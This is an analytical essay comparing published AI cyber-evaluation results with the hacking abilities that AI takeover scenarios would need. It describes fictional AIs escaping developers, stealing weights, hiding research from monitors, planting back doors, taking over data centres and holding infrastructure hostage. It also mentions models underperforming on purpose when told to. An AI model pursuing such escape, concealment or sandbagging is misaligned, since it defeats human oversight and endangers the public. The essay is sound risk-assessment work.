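# How far current AI hacking ability falls short of what AI takeover scenarios require

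## How intrusions unfold and how AI hacking is tested

In some scenarios of AI catastrophe, an AI system hacks into a country's power grid, water supply, telephone network and the computers that run them, and takes control. No AI system has done this, but AI systems have quickly become good at attacking networks that researchers build as test targets. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. It did so in three of ten attempts (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*).

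The test differs from the scenario partly in size, since a corporate network is one target and a country has a great many. There are also less obvious differences, such as that AISI had given the model access to the network before it began, and that nobody was trying to remove it. How much these details matter depends on how intrusions work and on what each way of testing an AI system can reveal.

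### The stages of an intrusion

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a public catalogue called ATT&CK that sorts intruders' methods under fifteen aims. Knowing five of these aims is enough to follow most news reports of a break-in. One possible target is a water company, with an office that sends out the bills and a plant where the pumps run.

The intruder first has to get into the network, which MITRE calls initial access. A clerk might type a password into a fake website, or the company might have forgotten an old server that faces the internet. The intruder can then do whatever the clerk or the server could do, which is usually not much. The second aim is therefore privilege escalation, which means gaining higher permissions, ideally those of an administrator, who can install software and change how the machines work. Lateral movement is the spread from the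 first machine to others in the same network. Persistence means keeping a foothold that survives a restart or a change of password. The last step is impact, when the intruder manipulates, interrupts or destroys something. At the water company, that might mean scrambling billing records. It might also mean disrupting the pumps, though getting to them takes much longer than it sounds.

Real intrusions rarely go through these aims just once and in order. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a simpler four-stage model, and NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) stresses that a persistent attacker may repeat these stages, probing for the next weakness. Preparing an attack on one chosen organisation can take months. This repetition gives defenders more chances to spot the intruder, which may stop the attack at any stage, but NCSC warns that intruders are harder to find and remove once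 they have settled in. Security professionals call the period between entry and detection the dwell time.

### Flaws, exploits, zero-days and patches

Software contains mistakes, and attackers can use some of them. The NCSC defines a flaw as unintended functionality that results from poor design or a mistake in implementation. An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to gain access or control. Finding a flaw and writing an exploit are separate achievements, and many people can do the first but not the second. A patch is the software maker's correction, and it protects only those who install it.

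A zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Zero-days are valuable (in 2016 NCSC spoke of prices in the hundreds of thousands of pounds), but they lose value once somebody notices an attack that uses one. Reusable versions then begin to circulate, sometimes within days, and attackers with modest skill can use them against anyone who has not patched. Many break-ins don't require a software flaw, since an attacker can, for example, guess a weak password.

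"An AI hacked a computer" can therefore describe intrusions of very different difficulty. The computer may be a neglected machine with a flaw that the maker fixed years ago. Or it may be a hardened target with current patches and layered protections, where the intruder needs a zero-day, a stolen password or someone's mistake, and then has to get past the next layer too. Reports of AI hacking do not always make clear which kind of target was involved.

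### Office computers and industrial controls

The computers in the water company's billing office are information technology (IT). The ones at the plant are operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. The basic arrangement is a loop in which a sensor measures something, such as the pressure in a pipe; a controller compares the reading with the target value; and an actuator, such as a valve or motor, makes the correction.

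Industrial control systems are run differently from office computers. Staff can restart a faulty office server, but restarting a plant's control system may be unacceptable because the process cannot stop without harm, and operators have to plan outages days or weeks ahead. For the same reason, patches arrive late, after both the supplier and the operator have tested them. According to NIST, office equipment lasts three to five years, while control equipment often lasts 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, so plants may run on operating systems that their makers no longer patch. Some control devices lack even password protection.

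Infrastructure may be easier to break into than it was, but causing a chosen physical effect is harder than getting in. Industrial plants used to stand apart from other networks, and NIST notes that ordinary networking equipment and remote access have left them far less isolated. However, control networks often use proprietary protocols and require skills that office IT staff do not have, and working out what a command will do to the physical process often takes an expert in that process as well as an expert in the controls. Hazardous plants may also have a separate safety system whose only function is to bring the process to a safe state when readings pass a limit. Traditionally this system has had no connection to the main controls, though some newer designs link the two. There is also no single system to seize. The American electricity supply alone runs through thousands of public and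 private utilities and rural cooperatives, though they depend on one another closely enough that a failure in one place can cascade.

### Agents, scaffolds and token budgets

A language model by itself only takes in and produces text, so it needs tools to attack anything. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, a program executes it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command, for as many rounds as the task takes. The software around the model that makes this possible is called the scaffold. It supplies the tools, and often a memory and helper agents to which the model can delegate part of the work.

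Scaffolds can substantially affect how well an agent performs. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised the average success rate on a public set of programming tasks by almost 40 per cent over the strongest model with a bare scaffold. The difference later shrank, for reasons AISI could not determine.

A model's score also depends on its token budget, which is the amount of text it may read and write on one attempt. A token is a word or a piece of one. When AISI tracks progress on short hacking tasks, it allows 2.5 million tokens per task. It describes this cap as relatively low and keeps it so that results stay comparable from year to year. On its simulated networks it allows up to 100 million tokens, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance would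 probably still improve beyond that. A score therefore applies to a model with a particular scaffold and budget, and the same model may do much better with different ones.

The American research organisation RAND gave people a set of hacking challenges and eight hours to work on them, with the best chatbots of August 2025 to help. Both novices and people with some technical background struggled, and hardly anybody solved the harder challenges. In a later study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), RAND gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that runs its models as agents. The agents solved each one in under an hour, with little guidance beyond a person stepping in when a process hung, and the whole set cost less than 20 dollars. The models were also newer, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the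 model and how much from letting it act. Even so, judging AI hacking ability by the advice a chatbot gives produces the wrong picture.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most published scores come from isolated tasks, typically capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained hacking exercises that the model solves by retrieving a hidden string. They are cheap to run and easy to mark, and timing people on them gives a common measure of difficulty. Researchers use them to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 per cent. This means the model would succeed four times in five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble AISI's and the model gets 2.5 million tokens for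 each.

An isolated task can show that a model has a particular skill, but an intrusion mostly requires combining many skills. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, notes that a complete operation can take an expert weeks or months. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) surveys the common public tests and finds none that covers exploit chaining or command and control, which means directing machines the attacker has already compromised.

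Chaining steps is hard because the risk of failure compounds. Suppose an attack needs 32 steps, the attacker has a 95% chance of success at each, and any failure ends the attempt. The whole attack would then succeed about 19% of the time. Raising the success rate for each step to 98% would bring the total to 52%. The odds will be better if the agent notices failures and tries another way, and worse if it sets off an alarm, but in either case a small change in reliability at each step makes a large change in the result. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models which do well on single tasks commonly fail when they must put tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the operational risk, but these failures seem to support the opposite conclusion, since a model that cannot chain tasks is less dangerous than its single-task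 scores suggest.

Cyber ranges directly test whether a model can chain steps together. A range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack, from reconnaissance to full control, and the 32-step attack took place on one. Success on a range is much stronger evidence than many solved exercises, but what it shows depends on how the range was built. AISI's ranges of spring 2026 represented small company networks with no defenders, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems to which it already had access, and declined to say how it would perform against well-defended ones. Sperisen and colleagues want tests with active defenders who can detect and counter the attack. They concede that these are far more complex and expensive to build, and the results would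 depend on how good the defenders were.

Tests on real software remove another simplification, which is that the designer of an exercise plants a flaw to be found. A real program may have many flaws or none worth finding. Zhuo and colleagues describe a benchmark, CyberGym, in which the agent receives an entire software project with no indication of which parts are vulnerable and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. This requires understanding how the parts of the program work together. The benchmark provides good evidence of how well an agent can find flaws, and it can uncover previously unknown ones. However, an agent that triggers a flaw has not yet exploited it, and the program is tested without a surrounding network or security staff.

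Real attacks have all of that, which makes them the only direct evidence that AI systems can get past real defences. Irregular mentions one in which a swarm of agents carried out an intrusion from start to finish over several days, getting past several points where the network required fresh authorization. But nobody designed these attacks as measurements. Outsiders seldom learn how many targets the attackers tried before one gave way, how well protected that target was, or how much a human did along the way. Attacks that failed quietly go unreported, as do those that nobody has noticed yet. One well-documented attack can show that something is possible, but measuring how often it would work requires repeatable tests.

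Uplift studies, like RAND's first one, measure how much a model helps a person. They matter for crime and terrorism, but in a takeover scenario the AI does the work itself, so results from tests of AI agents are more directly relevant.

### What a system can do and what it would do

All four kinds of evidence concern what an AI system can do, which Romero, Li and colleagues call its capabilities in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). Researchers have recently begun to measure separately what a system tends to do, which the paper calls its propensities. A system can have a capability but little propensity to use it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) gives the example of a system that communicates very well but is less likely to succeed at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. AISI found a similar gap for self-replication, a more worrying capability.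 Models' success rate on its simplified self-replication tests rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to self-replicate.

The comparison between present systems and takeover scenarios concerns capability. The scenarios assume a hostile AI and describe what it could accomplish. The tests also largely set aside whether an AI would choose to attack, since AISI explicitly directed Mythos Preview to do so. An attack that an agent makes without instructions is evidence of both its propensity to attack and its capability, but only the capability is relevant here.

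In practice, the separation is incomplete. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and distinguishes having an ability from showing it in a particular test. A model that refuses a hacking task or gives up early gets the same score as one that cannot do it. AISI also found that models can sometimes underperform on purpose when told to. Testers therefore work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. The less thorough that work is, the less informative a low score is.

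Estimating the gap starts with the takeover scenarios, because a shortfall can only be measured against a stated requirement. The second step is to gather test results and reported attacks. The resulting estimate then needs correcting, downwards where a test was easier than the real world and upwards where more tokens or a better scaffold would have improved the model's result. After that, each ability needs to be assessed separately. An average would mislead, since an attacker who lacks one necessary ability is stuck, however good the others are, unless something else can replace it. The rate of change comes after the size of the gap, because the date a gap closes depends on how wide it is. The final step is to compare the estimate with the assessments of government agencies that deal with real attackers and have information that published tests don't include. If they disagree, there is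 a mistake in one or the other.

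## What takeover scenarios require of an AI attacker

AI takeover scenarios differ widely in the hacking they require. In some, the AI only has to copy itself onto rented computers and keep paying for them. In others, it has to shut down power stations across a country. An AI that can do one of these may be far from able to do the other.

### From a story to a list of abilities

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed takeover scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its models, Agent-1 to Agent-5. In one of its two endings, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival, and AI systems gradually gain control of both countries and kill almost everyone in 2030.

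In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team tests Agent-2 in January 2027 and finds that it might be able to survive on its own if it escaped. It could hack into AI servers, install copies of itself, avoid detection and use the servers as a base for whatever else it wanted. Each step requires an ability that someone could test, and none requires attacking physical infrastructure such as pumps or power stations. Agent-2 has to get past the server owners' protections, find hardware powerful enough to run a very large model, hide from owners who would notice a stranger using their expensive machines, and carry on with a plan long after the break-in. AI 2027 calls it "unknown and in doubt" how well Agent-2 would manage the last of these as the weeks went by.

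The hacking ability a takeover requires also depends on how much people hand to the AI. In *AI 2027*, they hand over most of what it needs. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, has superhuman hacking ability and goals that its developer, OpenBrain, did not intend. It does not try to escape, because somebody might notice and because OpenBrain already trusts it with more and more work, including the company's own network security. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials and persuades the armed forces to let it develop weapons. Its Chinese counterpart makes the same case in Beijing. The two systems strike a secret bargain, robot factories spread around the world with official permission, and the takeover ends with an attack using biological weapons.

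"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives hacking only a small part in the takeover. Agent-4 perhaps uses it to hide some of its research from the company's monitors, and Agent-5 builds back doors into the copies of itself that handle official secrets. The ending where AI takes over never describes either system breaking into a power grid. Agent-5 could plausibly have launched an open coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people might still have managed to shut it down. That coup would have been the most informative episode about infrastructure, but without it the scenario doesn't show which networks Agent-5 would have needed.

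### Four classes of scenario

Other authors give hacking more to do, or less. Their scenarios fall into four classes, which differ in how much hacking they demand.

Escape is the least demanding scenario. The AI leaves its developer and runs on computers that it has rented or stolen. METR, an American organisation that measures AI abilities, described this in a 2024 threat model called rogue replication, in which AI agents outside anyone's control acquire money, spend it on computing power and make more copies of themselves while avoiding shutdown. METR's concern is whether such a population could grow and survive, which doesn't require an attack on infrastructure. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares begin the story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) similarly. Their fictional AI, Sable, gets a copy of itself out of its developer's data centre, then uses money, human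 helpers and eventually an engineered disease. Their argument is hard to turn into a list of abilities because they offer the story only as an illustration and expect a real AI to find a route that nobody has thought of.

The hardest part of an AI's escape may be copying its weights, the numbers produced by training that hold its abilities, to an outside computer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) pointed out that the weights of the largest models take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice someone copying them. In *AI 2027*, Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights, but a monitoring program spots the transfer. OpenBrain then closes many of its fastest outside connections, so that a similar theft of Agent-3, a file of about ten terabytes, would take more than three months. Running a stolen model is easier, since it requires only suitable chips and a description of the model's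 design. RAND cited an estimate in 2024 that running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

Data-centre control means that the AI stays where it is and secretly takes over its developer's machines. In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), a system called U3 does this while automating its company's research and appearing cooperative. It succeeds in large part because competition leads people to ignore most of the doubts about its goals. U3 is already superintelligent when it takes control, so the story does not establish the minimum hacking skill required. Kokotajlo and colleagues are more definite about the skill level. They expect Agent-4 to match a team of 200 top experts working for a month, and they think a system at this level would more likely than not gain full control of some of the servers it runs on. It could then decide what the staff saw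 on their screens.

Hostage-taking requires the AI to reach machines unconnected to its developer. For example, it gains the ability to damage a few power companies or waterworks and threatens to do so unless people leave it running. It would probably have to cause real damage once to make the threat credible, although a bluff might work if its other abilities were frightening enough. It also has to keep a copy of itself where the people it threatens cannot reach it. Writers have worked out hostage-taking in much less detail than escape.

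National seizure, the most demanding class, means disabling or running a whole country's infrastructure. Officials in *AI 2027* wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, but *AI 2027* does not play this out. RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examines some related dangers, including nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious interference with the climate. The news site The Sociable summarised the report as saying that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could cause considerable devastation if someone programmed it to and it had enough access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. An AI might obtain that access and power by hacking, or people might grant them.

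AIs might not need to be exceptional hackers to seize a country, as Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He thought it would be enough for them to have roughly human skills, want to disempower humanity, and be at least about as numerous as humans. By defeat he did not mean subtle manipulation, though on his blog, Cold Takes, he lists persuasion among the AIs' abilities, along with copying themselves quickly, which he calls crucial. Because the argument relies on the number of AIs, it does not depend on breaking into any particular network. But billions of copies need an enormous amount of hardware, and most of it sits in data centres that people own and can switch off. The scenario therefore requires less hacking skill from each AI but much more computing hardware.

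### The seven requirements

Together, these classes require seven abilities. The exact wording matters because each ability has a weaker version that is far easier to achieve.

1. Entering well-defended networks. The AI starts outside a hardened target whose staff look for intruders. Breaking into a neglected server does not count.
2. Finding and exploiting unknown flaws across many products. A single zero-day opens only the places that run that piece of software, and a country's operators run a great many different ones.
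3. Pursuing a plan for weeks. The AI has to remember what it has done, recover from setbacks and change course when the plan stops working, with nobody to correct it.
4. Staying undetected and surviving eviction. It has to hide for as long as the plan takes, and when defenders find and remove it in one place, it has to be able to carry on from another.
5. Producing controlled physical effects through operational technology. The AI has to get the effect it chose, such as opening particular breakers at a particular time. Crashing a control computer and seeing what happens is a weaker achievement.
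6. Doing this at many operators at once. If it attacks them one at a time, the first victims can warn the others.
7. Doing it without human operators, with its own compute and money. No person picks the targets, repairs the tools or pays for the servers.

| Requirement | Escape | Data-centre control | Hostage-taking | National seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Entering well-defended networks | Mainly to get past its developer's security | Starts inside, but must defeat internal controls | Yes, at a few operators | Yes |
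| 2. Unknown flaws in many products | Helpful | A few, in the developer's own systems | Helpful | Yes |
| 3. A plan lasting weeks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Staying undetected, surviving eviction | Mostly surviving | Mostly staying undetected | Undetected until the threat, then surviving | Both |
| 5. Controlled physical effects | No | No | Yes, probably at least once | Yes, and continuously if it wants to run things |
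| 6. Many operators at once | No | No | A few | Yes |
| 7. No human operators, own compute and money | Yes | The developer unwittingly supplies both | Yes, out of reach of the people it threatens | Yes, including electricity for its computers |

The only requirement that all four classes fully share is the ability to pursue a plan for weeks. A model that loses track of its work after a day is therefore poorly suited to any of them, however good it is at finding flaws. Only the two infrastructure classes require controlled physical effects. An AI could become very good at attacking office networks, and so get much closer to escaping or controlling data centres, without getting comparably closer to causing a blackout.

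How much an AI attacker needs stealth depends on the scenario. An AI that has copied itself to computers in thirty countries can survive losing some of them, even if everyone knows it has escaped. An AI trying to control its developer's data centres keeps everything in the buildings where the staff work, so a single discovery could end its attempt. This is why the fictional Agent-5 doesn't show OpenBrain's staff fake code, though it could. It judges the risk of discovery too high and lets them keep reading the real code, which they can no longer understand.

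An AI that seizes a country also needs electricity. If it switches off the country's grid, it may switch off its own computers too, unless they are abroad or have their own generators, which need fuel deliveries. To keep the grid running instead, it needs people or robots to replace failed parts. In AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the AI avoids this problem by waiting. Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese systems, turns against humanity only after it has a robot economy that can run without people.

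### How strong a human attacker would have to be

Security specialists have more experience judging human attackers than AI ones, so it helps to ask what sort of human group could meet the same requirements. RAND grades attackers on a scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, by the resources behind a single operation. The scale comes from work on the theft of model weights, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also uses it for the theft of research ideas. RAND did not apply it to takeover scenarios, so the last column here is only a rough judgement.

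| Level | People and time | Budget | Scenario class |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Escape, once the AI is outside |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, or an insider | Up to $1 million | Leaving the developer; data-centre control where internal security is weak |
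| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, with a state behind them | Up to $10 million | Data-centre control where internal security is strong; hostage-taking |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years, with state-level infrastructure | Up to $1 billion | National seizure, which needs many such operations at once |

A single competent criminal can rent servers under a false name, defraud people and break into unmaintained machines. Those skills are most of what an AI needs to keep running outside its developer, so this part of an escape is at RAND's OC2 level. Getting out is harder. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's security in mid-2026 is supposed to stop criminal syndicates but not states, and it takes a state, China, to steal the weights. But RAND counts insiders as OC3 attackers because defending against them costs about as much as defending against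 a syndicate. An AI that already works inside the company is an insider, so it may need far less skill than China did.

By the same reasoning, data-centre control requires OC3 or OC4, depending on how closely the developer watches its own AI. As a rough check, the estimate for Agent-4 is a team of 200 experts working for a month, or about 17 person-years, which falls between the two levels. OC3 can fairly be read as ten people working for six months, or 5 person-years, and OC4 is 100 person-years.

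Hostage-taking belongs at OC4 because states can apparently do something like it already. RAND cites an official US threat assessment that found multiple foreign agencies could penetrate and disrupt various kinds of US critical infrastructure. The leading cyber powers can run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, so they could maintain a few footholds at the same time.

Seizing a country's infrastructure would take more than OC5, the highest level on the scale. Even the most advanced states rarely carry out a single OC5 operation, and a national seizure would require many difficult operations at once. Suppose that compromising each power company took one OC4 operation. A state that carried out a hundred a year would need twenty years to get through two thousand companies, and it would lose access to the first ones long before it finished. An attacker could perhaps target only the companies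 that the others depend on, but those would also be the best defended.

RAND's scale is a poor fit for an AI because it combines money, skill, staff, infrastructure and existing access into one figure, and assumes that a stronger attacker can do everything a weaker one can. An AI might be far ahead in some of these and have almost none of the others. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, which in theory comes to more than 40,000 person-years of work a day. No state has ever had anything close to that, but a state has spies who can bribe an employee or walk into a building, and it can intercept communications with legal cover. Eight of the 38 methods of theft RAND lists are probably feasible only for OC4 and OC5 attackers.

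Bottlenecks also limit what extra labour can achieve. Agent-4's vast workforce speeds up research only about 50-fold, because it has to wait for computers to run its experiments. A hacker also has to wait, for example for a clerk to log in or for an engineer to connect a laptop to the control network. Extra copies of the AI don't shorten those waits at any one target, but they let it wait at many targets at once.

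### How much hacking a takeover needs

No state has publicly done what the top of the table describes, and people disagree about whether it is the right standard. Some think an AI could not take over without doing roughly this, while others think a trusted AI would need very little hacking.

Sceptics of an easy takeover can point out that even the strongest states, with thousands of specialists, large budgets and decades of preparation, are not known to have taken control of another country's infrastructure and kept it. An AI would have to do better while the people who own the computers it runs on tried to stop it. Even *AI 2027* gives this view some support. After China steals Agent-2, the American president orders cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese project. American officials already regard Agent-2 as a critical advantage in cyberwarfare, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage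 because China has cut the project's computers off from outside networks. Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist, makes a related case about extinction in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports his team's conclusion that it would be possible but extremely difficult for AI to cause human extinction.

This argument has two weaknesses. Killing everyone is harder than taking control, and an AI that had control would be in no hurry, so evidence that it would struggle to cause extinction is only weak evidence that it couldn't take power. What states are known to have done is also a poor guide to what they can do. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. States also hold back for reasons that a hostile AI might not share, such as the risk of retaliation.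 A national seizure may therefore require less capability than its absence from history suggests, though probably still a great deal.

The argument that takeover requires little hacking ability is that people give an AI much of what a hacker would otherwise have to steal. Agent-4 does not need to break into OpenBrain's security system because it runs the system. RAND's report on extinction treats access to critical systems and the power to make decisions as conditions for devastation, and a government or company might grant both to an AI because it is useful. When an AI still lacks access to something, the easiest way to get it is often through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked specialists how feasible various methods of theft were for each level of attacker. They thought that even OC1 attackers could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and deceived employees,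 since these methods rely more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. They were most worried about human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and getting people to talk. An AI that talks with a company's staff all day is well placed to do some of this.

But an AI that relies on trust needs other abilities, which may be just as hard to acquire. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of humans, yet its takeover still takes more than two years and requires two governments to cooperate. If people had become suspicious halfway through, the AI would have had to fall back on force, and hacking would have mattered again. The low bar for hacking ability also depends on how much access AI agents receive, which varies between organisations.

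Much of the disagreement depends on what access the AI starts with. An outsider that wants to black out a country faces all seven requirements. An AI that already has an administrator's account at a power company has met the first requirement there without any hacking, and its activity is harder to tell from ordinary work. It still has to understand the equipment, and its account doesn't work at other companies. A comparison of present systems with the seven requirements should therefore cover both an AI with no access and an AI with the access its owners have given it. If an AI does poorly without access, that is good evidence against a national seizure by force, but hardly any evidence against a takeover like Agent-5's.

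## Reading hacking-contest and cyber range scores

Published figures for AI hacking ability are usually either the percentage of exercises solved or the number of completed attacks on a simulated network. AISI reports both, and a reader who understands its figures can make sense of most others.

### AISI's graded exercises

AISI calls its collection of capture-the-flag tasks the narrow suite. It includes tasks on websites, cryptography, and reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without seeing its source code.

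The tasks fall into four tiers, according to who could typically solve them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* described the lowest tier as suited to someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks call for roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten. AISI had 96 tasks by then but used only 70 for comparisons over time, and just eight of those were at expert level. The labels are also rough, since seven months earlier AISI had described apprentice level as less than a year of experience.

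Models have improved quickly across these tiers. In early 2024 they completed apprentice tasks just over 10% of the time, and by late 2025 about half the time. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* summarised AISI's next round of tests, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on expert tasks, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%.

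GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is too small to mean much. AISI gives each model five attempts per task, and all four models' percentages are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, or 105 attempts per model. That would mean GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72, a difference of three attempts. The gap of about 20 points between these two models and the other two is less likely to be due to chance.

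A published average success rate of 70% could come from a model that always solves seven tasks in ten and never solves the other three, or from one that solves each task on 70% of its attempts. An attacker who can try again would much prefer the second model, since it would solve any given task within three attempts about 97% of the time.

Scores close to 100% are even less informative. Six of the tasks that AISI uses to estimate time horizons would take an expert eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did the same for five, and for the sixth once AISI lifted its token limit. A test that is saturated in this way shows that a model can do the hardest task in the set but not how much more it could do, and two models of different ability may get the same score. This is one reason estimates of how fast time horizons are doubling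 have become so uncertain.

Isolated tasks saturate because their difficulty is fixed while models improve, and harder tasks are expensive to make. Making one requires designing a weakness that experts can find only with great effort, then paying experts to spend a day or more finding it. AISI has timed people on little more than a third of its tasks and relies on estimates for the rest, and its longest task takes 12 hours. The format also makes the tasks easier for the model, because each task is known to contain a weakness and the model can keep trying until it finds the hidden string.

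Models are also reaching the maximum score on Irregular's single-task tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's newest flagship model averaged a 100% success rate both at simulated network attacks and at finding and exploiting flaws. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 94% and 85%.

Mythos Preview solves all of AISI's longest tasks but fails about 30% of its attempts at expert-level tasks. This is possible because a task's length is not the same as its difficulty. AISI notes that models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and easily complete others that people find hard. Because "expert level" describes the task, a model that solves most expert-level tasks may still be unable to do much of what an expert with ten years' experience can, including things that no exercise covers.

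### "The Last Ones"

AISI's best-known cyber range, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and Mythos Preview was the first to complete it. The network has about 20 machines spread over four subnets, or separable sections of the network. The attack begins with the attacker already inside the network.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, it must chain together reconnaissance, exploitation, credential theft, lateral movement and reverse engineering. The steps form nine milestones, and AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

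The scaffold is fairly simple. The model alternates between reasoning and running commands, and it has the tools in Kali Linux, a free operating system for security testers, plus some others. When the record of its work gets too long, the software condenses it. In July, AISI put the cost of a full 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, far less than the cost of 20 hours of an expert's time.

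AISI publishes the number of attempts that reached the end of the range and the average number of steps completed. Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 in April and finished three times. In May, AISI reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview had finished six times. That version also solved AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before.

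The newest published scores come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the American government's counterpart to AISI. By August, four publicly released models with private weights had solved the range, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, solved it once. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) of June 2026, reached step 11 on average.

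| Model | When reported | Attempts finished | Average steps | True success rate could be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 | 0–31% |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | – | 3–56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – | 26–88% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 | 0–45% |
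| Best American models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 | 26–88% and 35–93% |

The two scores are best read together. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps in April includes three complete runs of 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged just under 18, only a little further than Opus 4.6 got. When Mythos Preview failed, it stopped at about the same point as the older model, but unlike that model, it sometimes got past that point. The same calculation for Kimi K3 gives an average of about 15 steps in the nine runs it did not finish.

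A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or it may be losing track of a long plan. AISI says the trajectories alone don't show which. The difference matters for judging takeover scenarios because all of them need an AI that can pursue a plan for weeks, while the skill needed for one step might not matter elsewhere.

### What ten attempts can show

The last column of the table shows how uncertain a model's true success rate remains after ten attempts. The true rate is the share of attempts the model would finish if AISI ran the test a very large number of times. A model that finishes three of ten might have a true rate of 30%, but it could also be a weaker model that was lucky or a stronger one that was unlucky. The standard measure of this uncertainty, a 95% confidence interval, is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten attempts. If the true rate were 7%,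 the model would finish three or more of ten attempts only about one time in forty, and if it were 65%, it would finish three or fewer about equally rarely. For six successes in ten attempts, the interval is about 26% to 88%.

These two intervals overlap a great deal, so the completions alone are weak evidence that the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one. If the two were equally good and finished nine of twenty attempts between them, the later one would get six or more of the nine about 18% of the time by chance. The later checkpoint also completed the industrial range, which the earlier one had failed to complete, and this strengthens the case for a real improvement.

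Chance may also explain why GPT-5.5 has two different scores. At the end of April, AISI announced that the model had finished 2 of 10 attempts, a figure also reported in Digital Watch's summary and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Two weeks later, AISI's post on the pace of progress gave 3 of 10, without an explanation. AISI may have tested a different version of the model or run ten new attempts. If it ran new attempts, the difference is unsurprising, because two batches of ten by a model with a true success rate of 25% would give different counts about four times in five. Either way, these figures don't justify ranking GPT-5.5 above or below the first Mythos Preview.

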